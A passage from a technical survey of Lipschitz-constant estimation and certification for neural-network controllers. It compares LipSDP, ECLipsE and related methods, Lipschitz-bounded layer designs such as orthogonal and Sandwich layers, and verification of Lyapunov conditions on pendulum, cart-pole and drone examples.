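Each maximum is over all slopes between 0 and 1. A norm is convex, so the maximum occurs when every slope is 0 or 1, and we need only check the on-off patterns of one layer at a time.

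With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns, or 1,024 for ten neurons and about a million for twenty. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) ran SeqLip on random five-layer networks. It took 0.46 seconds with ten neurons per layer and did not finish within ten minutes with twenty. A greedy search over the patterns is faster, but it may miss the worst one and return a number that is too low. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) left SeqLip out of an earlier comparison, in *ECLipsE*, on the grounds that it is not a true upper bound. A certificate based on SeqLip therefore has to state that the search was exhaustive.

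### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. Wang and Manchester describe bounds of this type as the most accurate that can be computed in polynomial time. LipSDP applies the same kind of argument as the linear matrix inequalities for closed loops, but to the network alone.

The small network shows how it works. Let x be the difference between two inputs, and h₁ and h₂ the resulting changes in the outputs of the two neurons. The neurons' inputs change by 3x₁ and 4x₁ + 5x₂. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and by no more, so

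h₁(3x₁ − h₁) ≥ 0 and h₂(4x₁ + 5x₂ − h₂) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by h₁ − h₂. Expanding the brackets confirms that

41‖x‖² − (h₁ − h₂)² = (41/6) · h₁(3x₁ − h₁) + 2 · h₂(4x₁ + 5x₂ − h₂) + 41(x₁ − h₁/4 − 4h₂/41)² + 41(x₂ − 5h₂/41)² + (157/48)h₁².

Nothing on the right can be negative, so |h₁ − h₂| ≤ √41 · ‖x‖. This proves a bound of √41 ≈ 6.40, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

The solver searches for the smallest bound for which some set of non-negative multipliers, one per neuron (here 41/6 and 2), makes the remaining terms non-negative. Finding the multipliers takes an optimiser, but checking them only requires testing whether a matrix is positive definite. If the designer publishes the multipliers with the weights, a reviewer can verify the bound without trusting the solver.

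LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer and needs less computation than the full version, LipSDP-Neuron. The original paper also claimed a tighter variant with multipliers that couple different neurons. Wang and Manchester point out that this claim is false, as Pauli and colleagues showed with a counterexample in 2021. Xu and Sivaranjani add that Chordal-LipSDP, a later method that splits the problem into smaller ones, is valid only in its simplest setting. A reviewer should therefore check that the multipliers form a diagonal matrix.

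LipSDP can still be loose because it treats each neuron's slope separately. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP allows both neurons to be active at once, which would give a slope of 2, so it cannot prove a bound below 2. It also does not use the biases, which often make such combinations impossible.

The other limitation is computation time. Xu and Sivaranjani give it as order n⁴m⁴ for n hidden layers of m neurons, so doubling the depth makes it about 16 times as long. The computation took 13 minutes on a laptop for a random network with 20 layers of 100 neurons.

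### Solving one layer at a time

ECLipsE, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, splits LipSDP's large matrix into one small problem per layer. Start with M₀ = I. For each hidden layer i, choose a diagonal matrix of multipliers Λᵢ and compute

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

If every Mᵢ is positive definite, then √σ(WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ) is a valid Lipschitz bound for the whole network. Each Mᵢ contains all the information about the earlier layers that is needed in the calculations for the later ones. Splitting the problem by layer does not loosen the bound, but choosing the multipliers one layer at a time can miss the best combination. The split reduces the amount of computation to the order of nm⁴.

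ECLipsE-Fast uses one number per layer, λᵢ = 2/σ(WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ), and needs no optimiser. In the small network, W₁W₁ᵀ has norm 45, so λ₁ = 2/45 and the bound is 7.49. The table compares the methods on this network.

| Method | Bound | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 9.49 | 1.48 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 7.49 | 1.17 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 7.02 | 1.10 |
| LipSDP-Neuron, ECLipsE, SeqLip | 6.40 | 1.00 |

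The differences grow with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani report these bounds for random ReLU networks with ten neurons per layer:

| Method | 5 layers | 25 layers | Time for 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 21.0 | 564,727 | negligible |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 9.37 | 2,235 | 0.003 s |
| SeqLip | 8.72 | 2,206 | 2.7 s |
| ECLipsE | 6.94 | 239 | 18.4 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 6.78 | 328 | 2.5 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 4.94 | 26.2 | 2.2 s |

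The layer product is at least 4 times too large with 5 layers and at least 21,000 times too large with 25. For networks this small, LipSDP-Neuron is tighter and faster than ECLipsE. ECLipsE works layer by layer, which saves time on larger networks. In the 2024 tests, LipSDP-Neuron took 13 minutes on one network, while ECLipsE took 36 seconds and gave the same bound to three digits.

Most controllers in the earlier sections have two or three hidden layers. LipSDP-Neuron took 15 seconds on a five-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, so there is seldom a good reason to certify a small controller with the layer product alone.

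### Why published ratios disagree

The two papers by Xu and Sivaranjani differ widely on how loose the layer product is for a random ReLU network with 20 layers of 40 neurons. In the 2024 paper, the layer product is 3.431 and LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 2.430, a ratio of 1.4. In the 2025 paper, the figures are 5,187 and 3.193, a ratio of about 1,600.

Neither paper explains the difference, but the way the weights were generated may account for it. If the entries of the random matrices have a nonzero average, that average gives every layer the same dominant direction. The part of each matrix due to the average grows in proportion to the width, while the random part grows only with its square root, so wider networks should have tighter product bounds. The 2024 results fit this pattern. With 50 layers, ECLipsE-Fast's bound rises from 62% of the layer product at 20 neurons per layer to 91%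 at 1,000.

For zero-mean random weights, a rough calculation predicts very large ratios of bound to slope. A large square matrix of such weights stretches a typical vector by about half its spectral norm, and ReLU removes about half of a typical signal's squared length, which shortens it by a factor of √2. Each layer therefore stretches a typical signal by about 2√2 ≈ 2.8 times less than the product bound assumes. Over 29 hidden layers, these factors multiply to roughly 10¹³. In the 2025 paper, a random 30-layer network has a product bound of 3.07 × 10¹⁰ and a slope of 0.0015 at one test point, a ratio of 2 × 10¹³.

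Trained weights have neither a common average direction nor fully random ones, so these ratios are a poor guide to a real controller.

The 2024 tables also contain a probable error. CPLip, a method of Combettes and Pesquet, has the tightest bounds in them on small networks, but nearly every CPLip value is half the LipSDP-Layer value, to within rounding (0.469 and 0.938, for instance, or 1.885 and 3.770). That suggests a missing factor of 2. In the 2025 tables, the same method appears as AAO and is looser than LipSDP-Layer wherever it finishes. Anyone who certified a controller with the 2024 CPLip figures might have claimed a bound half as large as the one the method proves.

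### More recent estimators

GLipSDP, which Pauli and colleagues published in 2024, gives the same values as LipSDP-Neuron on all 20 of the smaller networks that Xu and Sivaranjani tested. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to depth. On a network with 70 layers of 60 neurons, its bound was 201, compared with 9,118 for ECLipsE and 7.4 × 10¹³ for the layer product. On most networks with wider layers, it did not finish within an hour.

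For very deep networks, users of LipSDP often cut the network into blocks and multiply the blocks' bounds. This brings back the misalignment problem at every cut. On the 70-layer network, LipSDP-Neuron with blocks of ten layers got the bound no lower than 1,760.

Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on pairs of trajectories, review two further developments. Several variants of ECLipsE-Fast keep its closed-form steps but choose the multipliers differently, for example from row sums of the matrix. EP-LipSDP rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue minimisation problem with the same optimum, which can be solved with gradient steps and much less memory. How tight the resulting bound is depends on how well the solver converges. LipDiff, an algorithm for solving EP-LipSDP, often returned bounds above the layer product in both papers by Xu and Sivaranjani, but in the tests of Wang and colleagues it gave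 the best results of any estimator that they combined with small gain.

A tighter Lipschitz bound improves the closed-loop guarantee only modestly. For the spacecraft docking controller, replacing the loosest estimator with EP-LipSDP lowers the small-gain bound from 2.10 to 1.79, which is still far above the 1.15 given by the test that includes every neuron.

### Global and local constants

All the bounds so far are global, meaning they hold for every input. A local Lipschitz constant covers only a stated region and can be much smaller. In the small network, on the ball of radius 0.5 around the input (1, 1), the first neuron's input is 3 ± 1.5 and the second's is 9 ± 3.2, so both neurons are always active. The network is therefore linear on this ball, and its local constant is exactly 5.10. Around (−1, −1), both neurons are inactive and the local constant is 0.

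Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 how to compute the local constant of a ReLU network exactly. They solve a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each undecided neuron has a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. In the worst case, every extra undecided neuron doubles the search, so the method suits small networks. It measures distance either by the largest component, which suits separate limits on each sensor's error, or by the sum of the components.

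Branch-and-bound methods reach similar precision by splitting the region. On a convex region, the Lipschitz constant is the largest of the constants on its convex pieces. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), splitting the line at zero leaves one active neuron on each side, and the bound falls from 2 to the true value of 1.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the 2025 method of Xu and Sivaranjani, uses local information without splitting. The region is a ball of radius r around a chosen input. For each layer, the algorithm does the following:

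1. Run the network on the centre of the ball to get every neuron's input there.
2. Compute a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to each neuron's input, using the matrix M from the previous layer.
3. Multiply that bound by r, which gives a range for the neuron's input over the whole ball.
4. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation on that range.
5. Choose the multipliers for the layer with these narrower slope limits, and update M.

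A ReLU whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero has a known slope and adds no looseness. If every ReLU in a layer is like this, the algorithm merges that layer with the next one. It also checks every solver result against the matrix condition and uses a closed-form choice instead if the check fails.

The next table shows the effect of the radius for a random network with 5 layers of 128 neurons. The network uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The layer product is 66.98 at every radius. The slope at the centre is 0.235, which is a lower bound.

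| Radius | Most accurate variant | Closed-form variant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.21 | 23.03 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 20.70 |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 15.21 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 11.51 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 10.88 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.29 |

At a radius of 1/625, the accurate bound agrees with the lower bound to three digits, so the local constant is known and the layer product is 285 times too large. At a radius of 5, the true constant could be anywhere between 0.235 and 12.21. Xu and Sivaranjani use only the slope at the centre as a lower bound, and a gradient search over the ball would probably have raised it. The closed-form variant runs in a fraction of a second, but its bound stays above 10 even on the smallest balls.

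A local bound isn't always smaller than a global one, because the methods choose their multipliers differently. On a network with 15 layers of 60 neurons, the most accurate local variant gave a bound of 28.3 for a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP-Neuron gave a bound of 16.2 for all inputs. Both bounds are valid on the ball, so the certificate can use the smaller one.

### Choosing the region for a controller

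If a controller's inputs provably stay in a known region, its certificate should use the local Lipschitz constant for that region, since the controller's behaviour elsewhere doesn't affect the guarantee. Suppose the cruise controller's output changes gradually with speed between 20 and 40 m/s but sharply at 80 m/s, which the car never reaches. A global bound would include the sharp change and could make a sound controller fail certification.

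The region must cover everything that enters the network, including sensor errors. If the car stays between 20 and 40 m/s and the speedometer can be off by 0.5 m/s, the bound has to cover measurements from 19.5 to 40.5 m/s. The region must also be in the units of the network's inputs. If the controller divides speeds by 0.5 m/s before they reach the network, the radius is 21, not 10.5.

With several sensors, the shape of the region affects the bound. If each of four scaled measurements can vary by ±1, the region is a box whose corners are 2 from its centre, so a single ball needs a radius of 2 to cover it. Covering the box with many small balls gives a tighter bound, but the number of balls rises steeply with the number of measurements.

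Using a local Lipschitz bound can seem circular, because the bound holds only in a certain region, and the proof that the state stays there may itself use the bound. A level set of a Lyapunov function V avoids this problem if the region contains the level set and the bound implies that V decreases from every state in the level set. The small-gain theorem in its usual form doesn't provide such a set, so using a local constant with it requires a separate argument that the signals stay small.

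Local bounds depend on the biases, whereas the global bounds from the layer product and LipSDP use only the weight matrices. Retraining the biases, or subtracting a different offset from a sensor reading, therefore invalidates a local certificate but not a global one.

### Trained networks

Xu and Sivaranjani also trained two classifiers for handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and penalised the size of the Jacobian when training one of them. At every radius tested, the penalised network had smaller local bounds and resisted attacks better, so the bounds do reflect real sensitivity.

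The penalised network's layer product is 236. Replacing it with local bounds made the certified radius 6.14 times larger on average across 20 test images. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound, so the local bounds are about a sixth of the layer product. This gap is much smaller than in the deep random networks. In the 2024 paper, the estimators gave very similar results on four trained three-layer classifiers, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend ECLipsE-Fast for such shallow networks because it is fast.

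These networks are close to many controllers in size, so a small trained controller may have a layer product a few times larger than its true Lipschitz constant. But their task is different, and these results can't replace a measurement on the controller itself.

### Transformers and large robot policies

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse and colleagues (2025) enforced Lipschitz bounds on transformers throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text with 21% accuracy. They had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4%.

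A bound of 10²⁶⁴ probably comes almost entirely from looseness that multiplies from layer to layer, and it does not mean that the model is that sensitive. But it is useless as a certificate, because it guarantees that the output changes by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

Many large robot policies are transformers of this size or larger, so certifying a whole policy with a layer-product bound looks impractical without a large loss of performance. The ECLipsE methods cover only plain feedforward networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. A more realistic option is to certify a small controller that sits between the large policy and the motors, and to treat the large policy's commands as an outside disturbance with known limits.

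### Measured bounds side by side

The table lists the main results, with depth given as the number of weight matrices. "Local" bounds hold only on a ball of the given radius, and the lower bound for these is the slope at the centre. The bound for the digit classifier is an estimate from the certified radii.

| Network | Depth | Product bound | Better bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron example | 2 | 9.49 | 6.40 (LipSDP) | 6.40 |
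| Digit classifier, trained with Jacobian penalty | 4 | 236 | about 39 (local, average) | not reported |
| Random, 60 neurons per layer | 5 | 2.57 | 0.447 (LipSDP) | not reported |
| Random, 128 neurons per layer | 5 | 67.0 | 12.2 (local, radius 5) | 0.235 |
| Random, 128 neurons per layer | 5 | 67.0 | 0.235 (local, radius 1/625) | 0.235 |
| Random, 40 neurons per layer, 2024 paper | 20 | 3.43 | 2.43 (LipSDP) | not reported |
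| Random, 40 neurons per layer, 2025 paper | 20 | 5,187 | 3.19 (LipSDP) | not reported |
| Random, 128 neurons per layer | 30 | 3.07 × 10¹⁰ | 1.80 × 10⁶ (local, radius 5) | 0.0015 |
| Random, 128 neurons per layer | 30 | 3.07 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0090 (local, radius 1/25) | 0.0015 |
| Random, 60 neurons per layer | 70 | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 201 (GLipSDP) | not reported |

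## Getting a tighter certificate and what it costs

Enforcing a valid Lipschitz bound does not guarantee a controller that both performs well and can be proved stable. The cap may make the controller too weak for its task, as it did for the aircraft controller with every layer capped. Or the controller may perform well but have a bound too high for the stability proof to succeed.

To check whether a tighter bound could help, the designer can replace the certified bound in the stability condition with the lower bound ℓ from a gradient search. If the condition then holds, better layers or a better estimator may tighten the certified bound enough to prove stability. If it fails, no Lipschitz bound can satisfy the condition, because every valid bound is at least ℓ. The designer then needs a proof that uses more information about the controller than a single number. The aircraft controller also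 needs such a proof, because even a network with the largest gain the small-gain condition allows would react very weakly.

### Why a normalised ReLU network falls short of its cap

Take a network with one output whose weight matrices all have norm 1. Its gradient at a given input is the last weight matrix multiplied alternately by the activation slopes and the earlier weight matrices. None of these multiplications can lengthen the vector, so any length lost in one cannot be recovered in a later one. The network therefore reaches a slope of 1 only where every multiplication preserves the vector's length.

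ReLU shortens the gradient by zeroing its entry for every inactive neuron. If the gradient is spread evenly over the neurons and half of them are inactive, its length falls by a factor of √2, so two such hidden layers halve the slope. Spectral normalisation shortens the gradient further. It sets only the largest singular value of each weight matrix to 1, so a gradient that points in any other direction may shrink a great deal.

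Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that a network cannot represent some simple functions if every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and every activation is increasing, acts on one neuron at a time and has slope at most 1. If such a network has slope 1 almost everywhere, it is linear. With ReLU, this is because the gradient keeps its length only if every neuron that affects the output is active, and the network is linear when all those neurons are active.

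For example, normalising both weight matrices of the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) to norm 1 gives ½|x|, which has half the permitted slope.

The theorem is a problem only for controllers that must be both steep and nonlinear, because linear feedback such as u = −Kx can use the whole budget. Anil and colleagues observed that as they tightened the bound, the neurons in ReLU networks stayed active most of the time, which preserved slope but made the networks less nonlinear. A tightly capped ReLU controller may therefore be little better than a linear one, which would have been easier to certify.

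### Orthogonal layers and sorting activations

An orthogonal matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. Anil and colleagues show that restricting the weights in this way doesn't stop a network from representing functions with slope 1 almost everywhere, because each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

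They obtain such matrices by Björck iteration, which in its simplest form repeats

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each round turns a singular value s into ½s(3 − s²). Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. If s starts between 0 and 2, the result never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so stopping early leaves the norm slightly too low, whereas stopping power iteration early leaves it slightly too high. Anil and colleagues used two or three rounds per step during training and 15 or more at the end, because 15 rounds at every step took too much computation for wide layers.

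The Cayley transform gives an orthogonal matrix directly. From any square matrix P, compute A = P − Pᵀ and then

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. W stays orthogonal however the optimiser changes P, but each training step requires a matrix inversion. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) needs less computation. It only divides each column of the weight matrix by a suitable number, and training then tends to push the singular values close to 1.

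ReLU discards part of the gradient even when the weights are orthogonal, so Anil and colleagues replace it with GroupSort, the length-preserving activation that Tan and Wu used for their chemical processes. For example, a two-layer GroupSort network can represent |x|. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. Both weight matrices have norm 1, and the slope of the output has magnitude exactly 1.

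Anil and colleagues prove that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, and *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves the same for a class of residual networks. These theorems do not limit how large the network must be, so they do not guarantee that a small controller will fit its task.

A network can still lose some slope where its layers widen. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that an orthogonal layer preserves the gradient's length only if it has no more outputs than inputs. A controller that feeds four measurements into 32 neurons can therefore lose slope in its first layer. Sorting is also not differentiable where two entries are equal, so it can't be used in proofs that need a smooth network.

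### The Sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester keep ordinary activations such as ReLU and tanh, and change what the bound applies to. Instead of limiting each matrix separately, they build the LipSDP condition into the network's parameters, so that every setting of the parameters satisfies it. Their Sandwich layer computes

h_out = √2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b),

where φ is the activation, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters, and exponentials of free numbers produce Ψ. To get a Lipschitz bound of γ, the network multiplies its input and its output by √γ.

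The proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz is short. Let z be a change in the layer's input, v = √2 Ψ⁻¹Bz the resulting change in the neurons' inputs, and w the change in their outputs. Because the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron. Multiplying each inequality by the square of that neuron's entry in Ψ, adding them up and writing q = Ψw gives

‖q‖² ≤ √2 qᵀBz.

The layer's output changes by √2 Aᵀq. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared length of this change is

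2‖q‖² − 2‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ 2√2 (Bᵀq)ᵀz − 2‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ ‖z‖².

The last step holds because ‖z − √2Bᵀq‖² cannot be negative.

The individual weight matrices can have norms above 1, as in the ReLU network for |x|. Let Ψ = I, let B be the column (1, −1)/√2, and let all four entries of A be ½. The layer then turns x into (|x|, |x|)/√2, and an output layer of (1, 1)/√2 gives |x|. Written as an ordinary network, this has two weight matrices of norm √2 each, as before. The layer product therefore gives a bound of 2, but the construction guarantees a bound of 1.

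Wang and Manchester prove that a network satisfies the LipSDP condition if and only if its weights have this form. Training can therefore reach every network that LipSDP could certify at the chosen bound, and the remaining looseness comes from LipSDP itself.

Fitting a square wave tests how close a network's slope gets to its Lipschitz bound, because a steeper slope fits the wave's jumps better. The table gives the steepest slope found as a percentage of the bound. SLL is a residual layer with its own semidefinite condition.

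| Bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

For the Sandwich network with a bound of 1, the product of the spectral norms is 65.9, so the final check recommended for spectral normalisation would reject a valid certificate. Training has already produced the multipliers ½Ψ², so the correct check needs no solver. It substitutes them and the exported weights into the LipSDP matrix and tests whether the matrix is positive definite for a bound slightly above γ.

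Training takes somewhat longer with Sandwich layers than with orthogonal layers. For image classifiers with 12 million parameters, an epoch took 23 seconds with Sandwich layers and 22 with orthogonal ones. With 48 million parameters, the times were 78 and 55 seconds, respectively. After training, the Sandwich layers multiply out to ordinary weight matrices, so the deployed controller runs as fast as any other network of its size.

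### Pendulum swing-up and Pong

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested these layers on two control tasks. In the first, a motor with a torque limit of 1 N·m has to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. They trained ten unconstrained networks with 32 neurons per layer and ten Sandwich networks with 21, so that both kinds had about the same number of parameters.

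The best known strategy for this task switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, and a Lipschitz bound limits such switching. A Sandwich network with γ = 4 still scored −157, almost the same as the unconstrained network's −153. When the measurements were delayed by 0.1 s, or had errors of size 0.11 chosen by gradient descent to lower the score, the bounded controller could keep the pendulum upright and the unconstrained one could not. Lowering the bound to 3 made the controller worse.

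They tried spectral normalisation on the video game Pong, not on the pendulum. The network sees the screen and chooses paddle movements, and a perfect score is 21. The table lists the steepest slope that a gradient search found, the score without interference, and the smallest average image change, in Euclidean length, that made the network lose. Each row is an average over four trained networks.

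| Layers | Bound | Steepest slope found | Score | Attack size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | n/a |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | n/a |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 20 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 129 |
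| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 54.0 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 99.2 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

Networks with spectral normalisation lost almost every point at Lipschitz bounds of 20 and below. At 100 they won, but they played worse than the unconstrained network and were hardly more robust. AOL layers also failed at the low bounds. With orthogonal or Sandwich layers and a bound of 20, the network scored no worse than the unconstrained one and was at least five times harder to beat. Barbara and colleagues conclude that spectral normalisation is too conservative, and they prefer Sandwich layers for the lowest bounds. At bounds of 20 and above, orthogonal layers withstood larger Euclidean attacks.

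Unused slope doesn't explain the whole difference. At a bound of 100, the normalised and Sandwich networks were about equally steep (42.4 and 42.5), but the Sandwich networks scored higher and withstood attacks twice as large. This may be partly because the normalised networks learned far more slowly. Barbara and colleagues used settings chosen for unconstrained networks, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

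The attack sizes are also not guarantees. The Pong attack searches for the largest change in the network's output at each frame, not the change that loses the most points, so a better-targeted attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. Neither experiment includes a stability proof.

### Verified regions for a pendulum and a cart-pole

Wei and colleagues compared the same kinds of layer on a task whose result is a proof. They trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, then verified a region that the closed loop cannot leave under bounded disturbances. The table gives the verified region as a percentage of the state space considered, averaged over networks with two, three and four weight matrices in V. The linear controller in the last row is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that was also the starting point for training.

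| Method | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 59.52 | 5.34 |
| Orthogonal layers | 61.31 | 5.30 |
| Sandwich layers | 73.75 | 5.40 |
| Linear controller | 23.28 | 0.19 |

On the pendulum, Sandwich layers enlarged the region by almost a quarter compared with spectral normalisation. Orthogonal layers alone added less than two percentage points. A likely reason is that the tanh activation still shortens the gradient. Wei and colleagues used tanh instead of a sorting activation because the verification needs V to have three derivatives.

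On the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, the three kinds of layer did about equally well, and all of them did far better than the linear controller. Changing the layers therefore does not guarantee a larger region. Percentages for different systems are not comparable, because a rounded region fills less of a box as the number of states grows. For example, the largest ball inside a cube fills 79 per cent of it in two dimensions, 31 per cent in four and 1.6 per cent in eight.

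Spectral normalisation did much better here than in Pong. V can be scaled to fit its cap, as explained earlier, and Wei and colleagues gave the controllers generous caps of 38 for the pendulum and 84 for the cart-pole, equal to or slightly above the gain of the linear controller. As a result, the certificates offer little protection against sensor errors. An error of 0.01 in the pendulum's measured state can change the torque by 0.38 N·m, nearly four times the 0.1 N·m of outside torque in the verified disturbance. Wei and colleagues suggest filtering the measurements, but the proof would then have to include the filter as part of the closed loop.

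### Derivative bounds and branch-and-bound

The verification must show that a function Φ is never negative in a region. For the decrease condition, Φ is V's guaranteed rate of decrease minus the required rate. Branch-and-bound covers the region with a box and computes a lower bound on Φ there. If the bound is negative, the method splits the box in two along its longest side and repeats the calculation on each half. It skips boxes that lie outside the region or inside the small ball around the equilibrium where the proof requires no decrease.

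How many boxes this takes depends on how good the lower bounds are. If Φ has Lipschitz constant K, then on a box with centre c and half-widths v,

Φ ≥ Φ(c) − K‖v‖.

Wei and colleagues also use the gradient at the centre and a limit H on the spectral norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

Φ ≥ Φ(c) − |∇Φ(c)|·v − ½H‖v‖²,

where |∇Φ(c)| contains the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A third bound uses the Hessian at the centre and a limit on the third derivatives. For the decrease condition, Φ has kinks, so they expand V and the plant's equations separately and combine the results.

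The Lipschitz cap makes these limits easy to compute. For a spectrally normalised V with k weight matrices and a Lipschitz bound of γ,

H ≤ γ^(3/2) · (k − 1) · max|φ″|,

where the last factor is the largest second derivative of the activation, 0.77 for tanh. The limit grows only in proportion to depth, while the corresponding limit for unconstrained networks grows much faster.

Suppose V has one input, two weight matrices and γ = 1, and that at some point V = 0.1 and its slope is 0.2. The Lipschitz constant alone proves that V is positive up to a distance of 0.1 from that point. The second bound, 0.1 − 0.2v − 0.385v² at distance v, proves it up to v ≈ 0.31, about three times as far. If every side of a four-dimensional box could grow by this factor, the search would need about 1/95 as many boxes. For a four-dimensional unit cube and a tolerance of 0.001, the formulas of Wei and colleagues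 give worst-case counts on the order of 16 trillion boxes for the first bound and 10 million for the second.

The next table gives the time needed to verify the decrease condition when V has two weight matrices. The method of Wei and colleagues and the version with only Lipschitz constants ran on a GPU. dReal, a widely used solver for formulas over real numbers, ran on a CPU.

| System | States | With derivative bounds | Lipschitz constants only | dReal |
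|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 0.2 s | 16 min, or over 1 h in half the runs |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s | over 4 h | over 4 h |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 min | not reported | over 6 h |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | 9.5 h | over 12 h | over 12 h |

Going from six to eight states multiplied the time by 68, so ten states could take about a month at the same rate. Depth is less of a problem. For the cart-pole, going from two to four weight matrices in V raised the time from 13 to 78 seconds.

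The certificates for the drone and the robot arm leave very little margin. They require V to fall at a rate of only 10⁻⁶ times the length of the state per second. Just outside the drone's excluded ball, of radius 0.12, the proof would allow a fall of 0.1 in V to take almost ten days, although the simulated drone settled in two seconds on average. The drone's certificate allows for a disturbance acceleration of 0.003 m/s², or 0.03 per cent of gravity.

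The program stops and reports success if every lower bound is non-negative or if the remaining uncertainty is at most 10⁻⁶. In the second case, the decrease condition may still be violated by up to 10⁻⁶, which is more than the required decrease at any state with norm below 1. Reviewers should therefore check which rule ended the run and insist on non-negative lower bounds.

### Bound propagation and persistent sensor errors

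Bound propagation starts from a box of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take, so it doesn't need a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The simplest version passes on only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. On inputs between −1 and 1, it gives a range from 0 to 2 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), though the true range is from 0 to 1, because it ignores that the two neurons share an input. Splitting the box at zero removes the error in this example. Better versions bound each output above and below by linear functions of the input, which preserve the direction of the controller's response as well as its size.

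The direction can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take the plant x⁺ = 0.7x + 0.1u with the controller u = −4 tanh(x + n), where the sensor error n is never larger than 0.05. Using only the Lipschitz constant of 4, the next state can be as large as 1.1|x| + 0.02, so the bound grows without limit. But for measurements between −0.5 and 0.5, u always lies within 0.052 of −3.8(x + n). It follows that

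|x⁺| ≤ 0.32|x| + 0.38 · 0.05 + 0.0052 ≈ 0.32|x| + 0.024.

If the state starts between −0.45 and 0.45, it therefore stays in that interval and settles within about 0.036 of zero, even with the worst sensor error at every step.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, use this idea for general networks. They combine a network verifier's input–output bounds with robust control theory to search for an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave. If the set respects the limits on states and actions, the closed loop always will. On a cart-pole, their certification result was five times better than the usual Lipschitz-based method's. A later version, *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2020), covers sensor errors that are bounded in each component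 and also applies to discontinuous networks, which have no Lipschitz constant.

Bound propagation becomes looser as boxes get larger and networks deeper. Splitting the boxes, as branch-and-bound does, restores precision, but the number of boxes grows steeply with the number of states. Software can also limit what can be verified. Wei and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN, a leading bound-propagation program, on their Lyapunov conditions. It verified that V is positive for all six of their systems, taking 11 seconds for the robot arm with eight states. It verified the decrease condition only for the pendulum, in 4.4 seconds, and failed with numerical or internal errors on the other five. Wei and colleagues were comparing the program with their own method, and the failures may come from how the program handles these particular formulas.

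### Choosing a method
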